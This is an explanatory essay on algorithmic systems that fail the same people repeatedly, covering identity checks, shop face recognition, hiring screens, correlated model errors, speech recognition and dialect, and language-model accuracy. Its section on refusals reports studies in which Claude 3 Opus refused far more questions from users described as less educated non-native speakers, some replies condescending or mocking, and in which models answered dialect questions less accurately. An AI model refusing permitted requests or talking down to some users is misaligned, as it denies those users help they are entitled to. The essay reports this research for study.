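Most identity checks allow several attempts, so a person is locked out only if all of them fail. Suppose 1% of people fail half of their attempts, everyone else fails 5%, and attempts are independent for any given person. The 1% then cause about 9% of failures on the first try. If the system allows three tries, they make up about 91% of the people locked out, because their chance of failing all three is 12.5%, compared with about 0.01% for everyone else. Retries greatly reduce total lockouts, but the remaining ones fall more heavily on people with high individual error rates. A vendor's failure rate per attempt is therefore of little use for identifying who loses access.

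India uses fingerprint checks in distributing subsidised food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a large randomised experiment on these checks in the state of Jharkhand. Requiring them reduced benefits by 10% for the minority of recipients who had not previously registered an ID. This figure does not show how often the same fingerprints fail. To measure that, the ration system would need to log every attempt by each household member over several months and record whether the fingerprint, the network or a missing registration caused each failure.

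In Britain, the Uber Eats courier Pa Edrissa Manjang lost access to the company's app in 2021 after selfie checks failed to match his face with his profile. He brought a discrimination claim with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission. He settled the claim in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software had treated him differently. His experience alone also can't show how failures were spread across other couriers.

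In *Failures in Face Recognition*, Schneier cites WIRED interviews with people with facial differences who said failed face checks had kept them from public and financial services. Many had similar trouble with phone locks and social media filters. A single bad enrolment photo is unlikely to explain why one person has trouble with several unrelated products, but interviews can't establish the error rate of any of them. Schneier concludes that such services need a backup that is easy to use. Without one, a person whom the software rejects on every attempt can't use the service.

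### Face recognition in British shops

Some British shops use cameras to compare customers' faces with a watchlist of suspected offenders, and the software alerts staff when it finds a match. A customer can be wrongly accused because the software made a false match, because the watchlist entry was wrong, or because staff approached someone other than the person in the alert. These errors differ in how likely they are to recur, although news reports often describe all three as facial recognition errors.

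*Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes how employees at a Sainsbury's in south London took away Warren Rajah's shopping and told him to leave. Sainsbury's and Facewatch, which supplies the system, said that staff had approached the wrong man after an alert about someone else. Both companies have an interest in clearing the technology, although Rajah did turn out not to be on the watchlist. He had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face to establish this.

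Byron Long's case looks more like a wrongful listing. In April 2025 a B&M shop in Cardiff told him he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. Camera footage showed he had bought and paid for a packet of cat treats. Facewatch again blamed human error. If someone had wrongly added Long to the watchlist, the software may have recognised him correctly, and would probably have done so on every later visit until someone deleted the entry.

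The cause is less clear in other cases. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* (October 2026) describes how staff at a Budgens shop ordered a woman to leave, accusing her of stealing meat the week before, although she had not been there for months. The cause could have been a false match at the door, a wrong watchlist entry made after the theft, or a mistake by staff.

These accounts describe single confrontations, so they are not evidence that shop systems repeatedly fail the same people. Finding that out would require a log of every alert, with the watchlist entry, the image from the door, and a later check of whether the match, the entry and the person approached were correct. Repeated errors would be hard to link to the same person, because a shop has no account number for a passer-by and would have to store an innocent customer's face to recognise them across visits. The Terrorist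 Screening Center faced a similar choice in 2006 and decided against collecting biometric data on people not on its list, even to reduce misidentifications, because of privacy concerns.

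## When several systems fail the same person: hiring tools and commercial models

A person whom one system fails can often turn to another. Someone wrongly accused in one shop can go to another, a job applicant can try a second employer, and a customer can switch voice assistants. This works only if the second system doesn't fail the same people. To find out, an analyst has to compare several systems' results for the same person, instead of one system's results on several occasions.

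### The failure matrix and the homogenization ratio

Toups and colleagues start from a failure matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. A cell contains 1 if the system fails the person and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a column is that system's error rate, and a row of all 1s is a systemic failure.

Inaccurate systems will often fail the same person by coincidence, so the share of such rows means little without a baseline. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues divide it by the share to expect if the systems failed independently:

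homogenization ratio = observed rate of systemic failure / (error rate of system 1 × … × error rate of system k)

A ratio of 1 matches the independence baseline, and a higher one means that the systems fail together more often than that.

In Toups and colleagues' results for DIGIT, a set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the speech services of Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings (the product of the three rates), or about 53. They actually failed together on 12.9%, or about 258, so the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 4.9.

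The ratio is hard to compare between sets of systems, because it tends to rise with accuracy. For two systems with the same error rate μ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, it equals 1 + ρ(1 − μ)/μ. With ρ fixed at 0.1, it is 2.9 at an error rate of 5% and 10.9 at an error rate of 1%. The table shows the same problem in four of Toups and colleagues' data sets. Its last two columns are calculated from their published rates.

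| Data set | Error rate of the best service | All three fail: expected | All three fail: observed | Homogenization ratio | Share of the best service's errors where the others also fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (text) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 | about 13% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 | about 53% |

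When the best service failed on an AMNIST recording, one of the other two usually got it right, but on DIGIT both usually failed too. AMNIST still looks about 40 times worse than DIGIT by the ratio. Someone deciding whether to switch services needs the last column, so a report should give it beside the ratio.

Comparing systems two at a time is not enough either, because correlations between pairs don't determine how often three or more systems all fail, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Suppose three systems each fail on half of all inputs. In one case, either none or exactly two of them fail on each input, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. In the other, either exactly one or all three fail, again with four equally likely patterns. Every pair of systems is uncorrelated in both cases, but the three systems never all fail on the same input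 in the first case, while they all fail on 25% of inputs in the second.

### Commercial services from 2020 to 2022

Toups and colleagues took their data from an audit that tested commercial services every year from 2020 to 2022. It covered eleven data sets, with three services for each, and three kinds of task: reading emotions from faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The error rates are now out of date, but in all eleven data sets the three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

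In the yearly tests, improvements to a service were less likely to help with inputs that all three services had got wrong. The researchers looked at every case where a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point. On average, the other two services had both failed on 27% of the inputs that the service had previously got wrong, but on only about 10% of the ones it went on to get right.

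Amazon's text service became more accurate between 2020 and 2021, but the number of systemic failures, texts that it and both competitors got wrong, stayed the same. Its error rate on a set of 12,000 texts fell by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected 78 systemic failures but began to fail on 78 other texts that both competitors also got wrong. About two thirds of its corrections were on texts that both competitors already got right. One likely reason is that a small change to a model mostly corrects narrow misses, and an input that all three services get wrong is less likely to be a narrow miss.

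Each row here is an input, not a person, so the 258 DIGIT recordings could include nearly everything a few speakers said, or an occasional mumbled digit from every speaker. In the second case, a speaker could simply repeat the digit.

Human experts also share failures. Toups and colleagues compared two medical models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. Both pairs shared more failures than would be expected if their errors were independent, and the dermatologists shared more than the models did. The models' rate of shared failures varied with skin tone. It was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists' results did not differ significantly by skin tone.

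### Whether shared components cause shared failures

One suspected cause of shared failures is algorithmic monoculture. Economists and computer scientists originally used the term for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues extend it to similar algorithms and propose that systems built from the same components, such as training data, will fail the same people more often.

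They tested this first on training data. From US census records, for example, they trained one model to predict whether a person has a job, another to predict income relative to the poverty line, and a third to predict health insurance. They compared training all three models on the same people with training each on a different random sample of the same size. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models trained on the same people generally had a higher homogenization ratio. The researchers attributed the exceptions partly to the small number of systemic failures. When they calculated the ratio for racial groups instead of individuals, it stayed close to 1, so comparing groups would have missed most of the effect.

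The second test concerned foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and its results were mixed. The researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the hypothesis, models trained from scratch on these photographs shared more failures than models adapted from CLIP, a foundation model for images. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs.

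Models that left CLIP unchanged and added only a simple classifier shared more failures than models that retrained all of it. But with a language model, an adaptation method that left 99.92% of the original parameters unchanged led to about as many shared failures as retraining everything. So counting shared components is a poor way to predict how often systems will fail together. The language result applies only to groups, because each task used different texts.

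### One hiring vendor and 3.4 million applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* follows real people through several decisions, which the commercial audit could not do. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from the vendor pymetrics of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor's online games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the vendor's database. The model then either recommends an applicant or doesn't.

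On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat these as rejections, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and employers were unlikely to look further at those not recommended.

Only people who applied more than once could be rejected repeatedly, and 84% applied just once. Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each application had independently had a 41.8% chance of rejection, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Under the beta-binomial model, an intraclass correlation of about 0.22 would raise that share to 10%.

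The study's headline figure comes from only 522 people, those who made exactly ten applications. The models rejected 4% of them, or about 21 people, from all ten positions, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5% to 6%. The same rough calculation for independent decisions predicts fewer than one such person. The study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also predicted a lower rate of rejection from every position than was observed, for every number of applications.

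In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other. But very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies. Most repeated rejections came from different models that used the same person's stored game results, and 12 of the 16 games were common to all positions.

In the economists Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with invented job applications, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers' responses were independent of one another. Of 124 applicants with ten applications each, 3.2% got no reply from any employer, compared with an expected 6.4%. Of 279 with twelve each, 4.7% got no reply, compared with an expected 3.7%.

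Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a feature of centralised algorithmic screening. But the invented applicants were too similar to show how much employers using unrelated methods would agree about real applicants. The dermatologists' results also show that people can make the same errors without sharing a vendor.

### Would more applications help?

The vendor could rerun its models, so the researchers could examine what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They obtained results from 495 models for 939 of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. No one was rejected by every model, and everyone got at least 52 recommendations.

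Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also sampled from a more realistic pool of models for each person. The pool contained the models that had actually assessed that person and any model that shared an applicant with one of those, 145 models on average. It took 25 applications for the share of people rejected by every sampled model to fall below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

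The figure of 25 is an average over applicants, so it is too low for the worst-served ones. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to 25 positions drawn at random from all 495 models, they would still have about a 6% chance of being turned down by all of them. They would need about 60 applications to bring that chance below 0.1%. Employers may also reject applicants whom the models recommend.

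The pymetrics models disagreed enough to give everyone a chance somewhere, but their decisions still overlapped enough that some people needed far more attempts than others. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) contrasts two accounts, and this pattern fits neither. In the first, many systems behave like a single model and shut out the same people. In the second, equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which one an institution happens to use.

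### Racial gaps that disappear when positions are pooled

US regulators usually define adverse impact as a selection rate that is less than four fifths of the most-selected group's, where the difference is statistically significant. Across all pymetrics positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, which is too high to count as adverse impact.

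When the researchers tested each position separately, however, they found adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 of 772 positions (10.6%), after correcting for the number of tests. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. The true numbers are probably higher, because most applicants had not stated their race and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 had done so.

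Pooling results across positions can hide such gaps. Suppose the recommendation rate is 60% for both Black and white applicants at nine positions, but at a tenth it is 60% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. If every position has the same number of applicants from each group, the pooled rates are 57% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. The ratio of the pooled rates is 0.95, although the ratio at the tenth position is 0.5.

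New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge the data. An audit of pymetrics done this way would have reported the 0.90 and missed all 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring adverse impact separately for each position. That would still not reveal individuals whom the models keep rejecting, because selection rates don't show which applications came from the same person. To find those individuals, an auditor would need applicant identifiers that work across employers.

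### Repeated rejection is not yet repeated error

The pymetrics records don't show how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. Some people may deserve rejection from every position they try. *Picking on the Same Person* gives the example of would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. The researchers also had no outside evidence on how well the models identify good employees. The rate of repeated error could therefore be much lower than 4%.

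Applicants also choose where to apply. Someone who applies for ten jobs in finance faces ten models trained on finance staff, and these jobs may legitimately require similar people. The independence baseline accounts for positions that reject many applicants, but not for people who keep applying to unsuitable positions. The simulation partly answers this objection, since everyone would have received recommendations from at least 52 models. But those models could be for jobs the person doesn't want or lives too far away to take.

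Repeated rejection can also show up in the data because people stop applying once they succeed. Suppose every decision is independent, with a 41.8% chance of rejection, and people stop after their first recommendation or their tenth application. Everyone who reaches a tenth application has already had nine rejections, so about 42% of them end up with ten, even though no decision depended on who they were. Real applicants don't follow such a strict rule, and discouragement has the opposite effect because it makes rejected people give up early. The simulation avoids this problem too, because it scored people on positions whether or not they had applied. Its results also showed more repeated rejection than independence predicts, so stopping can't be the whole explanation.

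Employers could provide better evidence by interviewing a random sample of the applicants the models rejected, hiring the suitable ones and recording how they performed. If people rejected many times did as well as those rejected only a few times, the repeated rejections would look like errors.

When every screening model wrongly rejects the same person, the total number of people who find work does not necessarily fall. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs and employers fill them all, ten people are left without one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Once the first firm hires its top candidate, the candidate it ranked second can become the next firm's first choice. A shared algorithm leaves more people without work only if firms leave jobs empty when no remaining candidate scores above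 a fixed threshold.

However, the number of people left out does not show whether they are the same people each time. In one of Hedden and Raghavan's examples, three candidates apply to two firms with one job each. Firm 1 prefers A, then B, then C, and Firm 2 prefers A, then C, then B. If Firm 1 hires first, B gets no job, and if Firm 2 does, C gets none. Suppose the firms hire every year and take turns going first. B and C would each miss out half the time, but if both firms used Firm 1's ranking, C would miss out every year. One person is jobless each year in either case, so the difference would show only if we counted how often each person missed out over several years.

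Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated both situations with 20 language models that rated 60 résumés for 30 jobs. When each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would have been 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently, and 75% if they had all used the same model. The researchers then let each firm hire one person and each applicant accept one offer. With a shared model, the people who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone only about twice as likely to find a job under a shared model, compared with about seven times as likely if firms ranked people at random.

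### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many people check one chatbot's answer by asking another. This check can fail if both models get the question wrong, and it is especially misleading if they give the same wrong answer, because the agreement looks like confirmation.

Kim and colleagues measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models in pairs on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may have occurred only because one wrong option was more tempting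 than the others.

The agreement was even stronger on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Voting helps so little because the models tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

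Larger panels have the same problem. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17 (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers can get those 17 problems right.

When every model fails on a row, the marking may also be at fault. If the answer key is wrong, the most capable models will all appear to fail. Chen had to regrade the results after finding that the first marking program had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Anyone reporting systemic failures should check those rows by hand.

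Jo and colleagues showed with their adjusted baselines that difficult questions explain part of the overlap. But they also found a pattern that difficulty doesn't easily explain. When they described each of 451 mostly open models by two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters. The clusters seemed to follow developer and model family, and did not correspond to subjects such as mathematics or reading.

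It might seem best, then, to choose a second model from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. For two models that wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, with a correlation of ρ between these errors,

rate at which both accept a false statement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

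A more accurate second model would usually reduce shared errors more than one from a different family. If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but halving both error rates reduces it to 4.2%. The experiments gave similar results. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, ρ was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs within families, but the rate of shared errors was 8.9%, compared with 9.8% within families. With another method, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

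Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave each model pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't detect the rest, because two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one each give consistent answers.

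## Speech recognition and language models: repeated failures for speakers of some dialects

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Because people bring their way of speaking to every device and conversation, a system that handles a dialect badly may fail the same speakers whatever they ask for. Speech researchers can test whether this happens to individuals, because many collections of recordings identify the speaker. Language model researchers rarely can, because most of their studies use invented users or single texts.

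### Word error rate

Researchers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which compares the machine's transcript with one made or corrected by people:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine replaced with others (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words in the human transcript. If someone says "call my aunt at six" and the machine writes "call my at sixty", there is one deletion and one substitution in five words, so the WER is 40%. The WER can exceed 100% if the machine adds enough words.

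Word error rate (WER) gives every error the same weight. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) points out that a word-by-word comparison penalises "gonna" for "going to" as much as a serious mistake. It also describes earlier work in which most errors for speakers of West Yorkshire English were substitutions, while most errors for speakers of standard southern English were missing words. Two people with the same WER can therefore get quite different transcripts.

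WER also measures errors per word, whereas users experience failures per request. If errors were independent, a WER of 3% would put at least one error in about 14% of five-word requests, and a WER of 32% would do so in about 85%. In practice, errors cluster. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested eight systems on people with dysarthria, a condition that weakens control of the speech muscles, and found that the error rates of single utterances tended to form two groups, one low and one high. An average of 50% might therefore mean that half of a speaker's requests work and half fail completely. For this reason, an individual's error rate should be the share of their requests that fail rather than the share of words that are wrong.

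### What the racial gap of 2020 leaves open

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 excerpts from each group, averaging about 17 seconds, and matched them on length and on the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, with rates of 27% and 15%.

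Companies have long since replaced those systems, but the distribution of their errors is still instructive. Koenecke and colleagues averaged each excerpt's WER over the five services and treated anything above 50% as unusable. By that standard, 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts were unusable, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. That is about 14 times the rate, although the Black speakers' average WER was less than twice as high.

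The gap was equally large when members of both groups said identical phrases, so different subject matter doesn't explain it. Dialect seems to explain part of it. The researchers counted features of African American English per word in a sample of excerpts from each site with Black speakers. (Some of the studies below call this dialect African American Vernacular English.) Princeville, North Carolina, had the most features per word and a median WER of 38%. Washington had fewer, and a median of 31%. Rochester, New York, had the fewest, and its median of 20% was close to the 18% and 15% of the two Californian sites with white speakers. An average for "Black speakers" therefore combines people with very different error rates.

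These are still results for excerpts, not people. The unusable 23% is about 490 excerpts. Since each Black speaker supplied 29 on average, those could be everything that 17 people said, or about seven excerpts from each of the 73. The published standard error for the Black speakers' average, 0.4 percentage points, also appears to be calculated as if all 2,141 excerpts were independent. If excerpts from the same speaker had a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 1.2 points. A 16-point gap would still be clear after that correction. The differences between towns are less certain, and Koenecke and colleagues warn that each town had too few speakers to support general conclusions.

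A newer audit, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), tested four of the same companies on speakers from the Pacific Northwest and traced errors to particular pronunciations. For example, the transcripts had "cot" for "caught" when speakers kept a vowel that many people in the region have merged with another. Someone who pronounces a word the same way every time may therefore get the same error every time. The pronunciations that caused the most trouble differed between services, so changing provider might help some of these speakers.

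### Thirteen men, one recogniser

Wormald and Harrington report an error rate for each speaker, which the American averages leave out. The speakers were thirteen young men from Bradford or Leicester with Anglo or Punjabi family backgrounds. Each contributed five minutes of conversation recorded in a quiet room, which the researchers transcribed with CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper model.

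The average word error rate for the thirteen men was 9.88%. Nine of them had rates between 6% and 8.5%. The lowest rate was 3.06%, and the highest was 32.39%, for a man the study calls Matthew. His transcript contained 399 errors, roughly 30% of the total. Without him, the average would have been about 8%.

Chance can't explain this spread. Each man spoke about 1,000 words, so if every word had the same 9.88% risk of error, nearly all the rates would have been between 8% and 12%. Errors on neighbouring words are related, which widens the range. But even if the 1,000 words counted as only 100 independent ones, Matthew's rate would be more than seven standard deviations above the average. The study can't show whether his error rate would be as high next month, because it has only one sample of each man's speech.

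Family background is a poor predictor of which speakers had high error rates. CrisperWhisper did worse on average for the Anglo speakers, but there were only four of them. They included the three men with the highest error rates, while the fourth had an ordinary result. Wormald and Harrington attribute many of the errors for one of the three, Jake, to his Bradford accent, in which "the" can shrink almost to nothing. For the other two, Matthew and Andy, they point instead to loose articulation and an unusually forward tongue position. Matthew also spoke fast and often repeated words or broke them off.

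None of these features predicted errors by itself. The man who hesitated most had an average number of errors, because most of his hesitations were "uh" and "um", which CrisperWhisper transcribed correctly 93% of the time. Wormald and Harrington call Matthew's poor result "completely predictable" from the combination of features, which is too strong, because they identified the combination after seeing the errors and only Matthew had all of the features. To test the explanation, they would need to find other speakers with the same combination and see whether the recogniser also transcribes them poorly.

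A few people like Matthew can also create an apparent gap between groups. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examined Fair-speech, a data set made for comparing demographic groups, and found that some of its narrower subgroups had too few speakers for their extreme error rates to be reliable. Patterns also vary between data sets. Koenecke and colleagues found a WER of 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, whereas *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) found no substantial difference by gender but higher error rates for younger speakers.

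### Why speaker traits explain so little of the word error rate

*Beyond Word Error Rate* uses the term "diversity tax" for the extra burden that recognition errors put on people with marginalised or atypical speech. It tested whether speaker traits influence word error rate (WER) by running about 185,000 recordings from five data sets through four open recognisers. Its regression included the speaker's age, sex, native-speaker status and any speech disorder, along with recording quality, length, data set and recogniser. Together, these factors accounted for only 4% of the variation in WER.

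It accounted for 29% of the variation in EmbER, a measure that adjusts for how close the wrong word is in meaning to the right one. In one of the audit's examples, a recogniser turned "the store" into "this store", and in another it turned "plastic snake" into "plastic snack". Both errors had the same WER, but the second had ten times the EmbER.

WER could still differ widely between individuals, even though the regression explains only 4% of its variation. The regression has no term for the individual, so if the recogniser serves a man like Matthew badly but serves other men of his age and native language well, that difference would fall in the unexplained 96%. The WER of a single short recording is also very noisy, and because it has no upper limit, a few transcripts full of invented words can dominate the variation. Match error rate, a related measure that can't exceed 100%, ignores meaning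 but also tracked speaker traits more closely than WER did, so attention to meaning can't be the whole reason for EmbER's better result.

The four recognisers in the audit had high average error rates, as measured by EmbER, on recordings of people with speech disorders, and their results for these recordings differed relatively little. These speakers would gain less from switching recognisers than someone whose speech only one recogniser handles badly.

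### Wrong answers from language models

A language model can also get a question wrong because of how the question is worded. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 2,850 exam questions and 1,333 logic puzzles, in both standard American English and African American English. They used a language model to rewrite the standard versions in African American English, following rules for 11 grammatical features of the dialect.

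Every model was less accurate on the dialect version in every subject area. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and technology and 4 on the logic puzzles. The accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science.

The rewriting may have caused some of this drop. When Zhou and colleagues converted the questions back into standard English, they found 93.7% agreement in meaning with the originals. If the other 6.3% of questions had become so garbled that GPT-4 Turbo could only guess among four options, its accuracy in social science would have dropped by about 4 points, not 14. Native speakers rated the rewritten sentences 8 out of 10 for realism, but a realistic sentence can still lack a detail needed to answer the question.

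The researchers also asked 100 of the questions ten times each. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 88% to 76% in dialect, and its answers to the same question varied more. Some of the extra errors therefore did not occur every time, and asking again might have produced the right answer, but only users who suspected that the first answer was wrong would have had a reason to ask again.

All seven models are now old. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 31 questions in Saudi dialect, and native speakers decided what a good answer had to contain. In one expression, a word that usually means "blue" is a verb, and the whole phrase means "dash to the shop and come back". Models earned points for each element they got right and lost points for errors they introduced. The average scores were 53.1% for Kimi K3, 52.6% for GPT-5.6, 50.7% for Gemini 3.7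 and 42.7% for Claude Opus 5. The most common fault was misleading or unclear framing, such as the wrong level of formality, which made up 37% of errors. Fabrications made up 11%.

These scores are low partly because the researchers revised or dropped any question that a model had answered perfectly in a trial. They also didn't ask equivalent questions in formal Arabic, so the scores can't show how much worse dialect speakers fare. Finally, the questions test knowledge about the dialect, but a Saudi user rarely needs a familiar idiom explained and does need a model to understand one used in a request about something else.

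In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked language models the same questions but varied a short invented biography of the user placed before each one. The questions came from two tests, one on common misconceptions and one on science. On the misconceptions test, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were all less accurate for users described as having little education or as non-native speakers of English. The differences on the science test were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

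### Simpler explanations are not necessarily worse

Zhou and colleagues also compared the explanations that came with the answers. On a standard readability scale, where higher scores mean easier reading, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 40.5 for questions in standard English and 48.5 for the same questions in dialect. All seven models' explanations scored higher for the dialect questions. The explanations for dialect questions also used more tentative language and more words about social relationships.

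Zhou and colleagues regard the lower complexity as probably harmful, since it may reflect an assumption that the reader is less educated. But the readability scale is based only on sentence and word length, and many readers would prefer the easier text. A fairer test would give both explanations to people who don't know the answer, without saying which question each came from, and measure how much they learn. If the simpler versions left out steps, readers would do worse on a follow-up question. A user who got such versions every day could fall behind even if none of the answers was plainly wrong.

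### Refusals depend on the model, the task and the cue

Users can more easily notice when a language model refuses to answer a request than when it gives a wrong answer. Research conflicts on whether models refuse particular groups more often.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the user's biography described a less educated non-native speaker, and 3.6% when there was no biography. It often answered the same questions correctly for other users. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase in refusals. The biographies were crude, and the researchers acknowledge that caricatures may have exaggerated the results.

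In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 tweets in African American English, and human translations of them into standard English, for traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of the dialect prompts and 39% of the standard ones, a gap of only about two standard errors if each tweet counts as one independent observation. After one refusal, Llama was more likely to refuse the same tweet again. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini almost never refused, and neither refused any tweet more than once in five attempts.

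Not all of Llama's refusals should count as failures. The usual reason given was that the request involved profiling or judging individuals, which is a reasonable response when asked to rate someone's laziness from a tweet. The tweet's author was also not the user, so the result shows a persistent reaction to a text, not that anyone's own requests were repeatedly refused.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give the two versions of a tweet the same scores. Its refusal rate fell sharply, to 5.5% for dialect and 2.9% for standard English, but the ratio of the dialect rate to the standard English rate rose from 1.1 to 1.9.

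Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, varied both the user's stated identity and the wording of the request. One of their two models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white, and much less often when the prompt hinted at an identity through dialect instead of stating it. The other model never refused. The researchers conclude that dialect makes a model less likely to refuse. For African American English, however, leaving out the description of the user may explain most of the drop, because refusals were about as rare for standard English with no description. Nearly all the "refusals" were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and the study used a single artificial wording for each dialect.

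| Study | Comparison | Model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Less educated, non-native user / no description | Claude 3 Opus | 11% / 3.6% |
| | | GPT-4 | 0.03% / 0.19% |
| | | Llama 3 8B | 1.8% / 2.0% |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Tweet in dialect / in standard English | Llama-3.1-8B | 42% / 39% |
| | | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.0-mini | Near zero for both |
| Haq and Saldías | Stated Black identity / stated white identity | Gemma 3 12B | Higher / lower |
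| | | Qwen3-VL 8B | None |

These results are compatible because they come from different models, tasks and definitions of refusal. They don't show that language models in general refuse dialect speakers more often. An analyst has to test the particular model and retest it after each update.

### From a group effect to repeated failure

Even the largest of these gaps in refusals would, by itself, do little to concentrate errors on the same users. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users are less educated non-native speakers, and that the chatbot refuses 11% of requests from each of them and 3.6% from everyone else. The intraclass correlation would be about 0.012, no higher than the correlation for the sexes of children in the Saxon families. A user with the 11% rate would have roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of having at least 10 of 20 requests refused.

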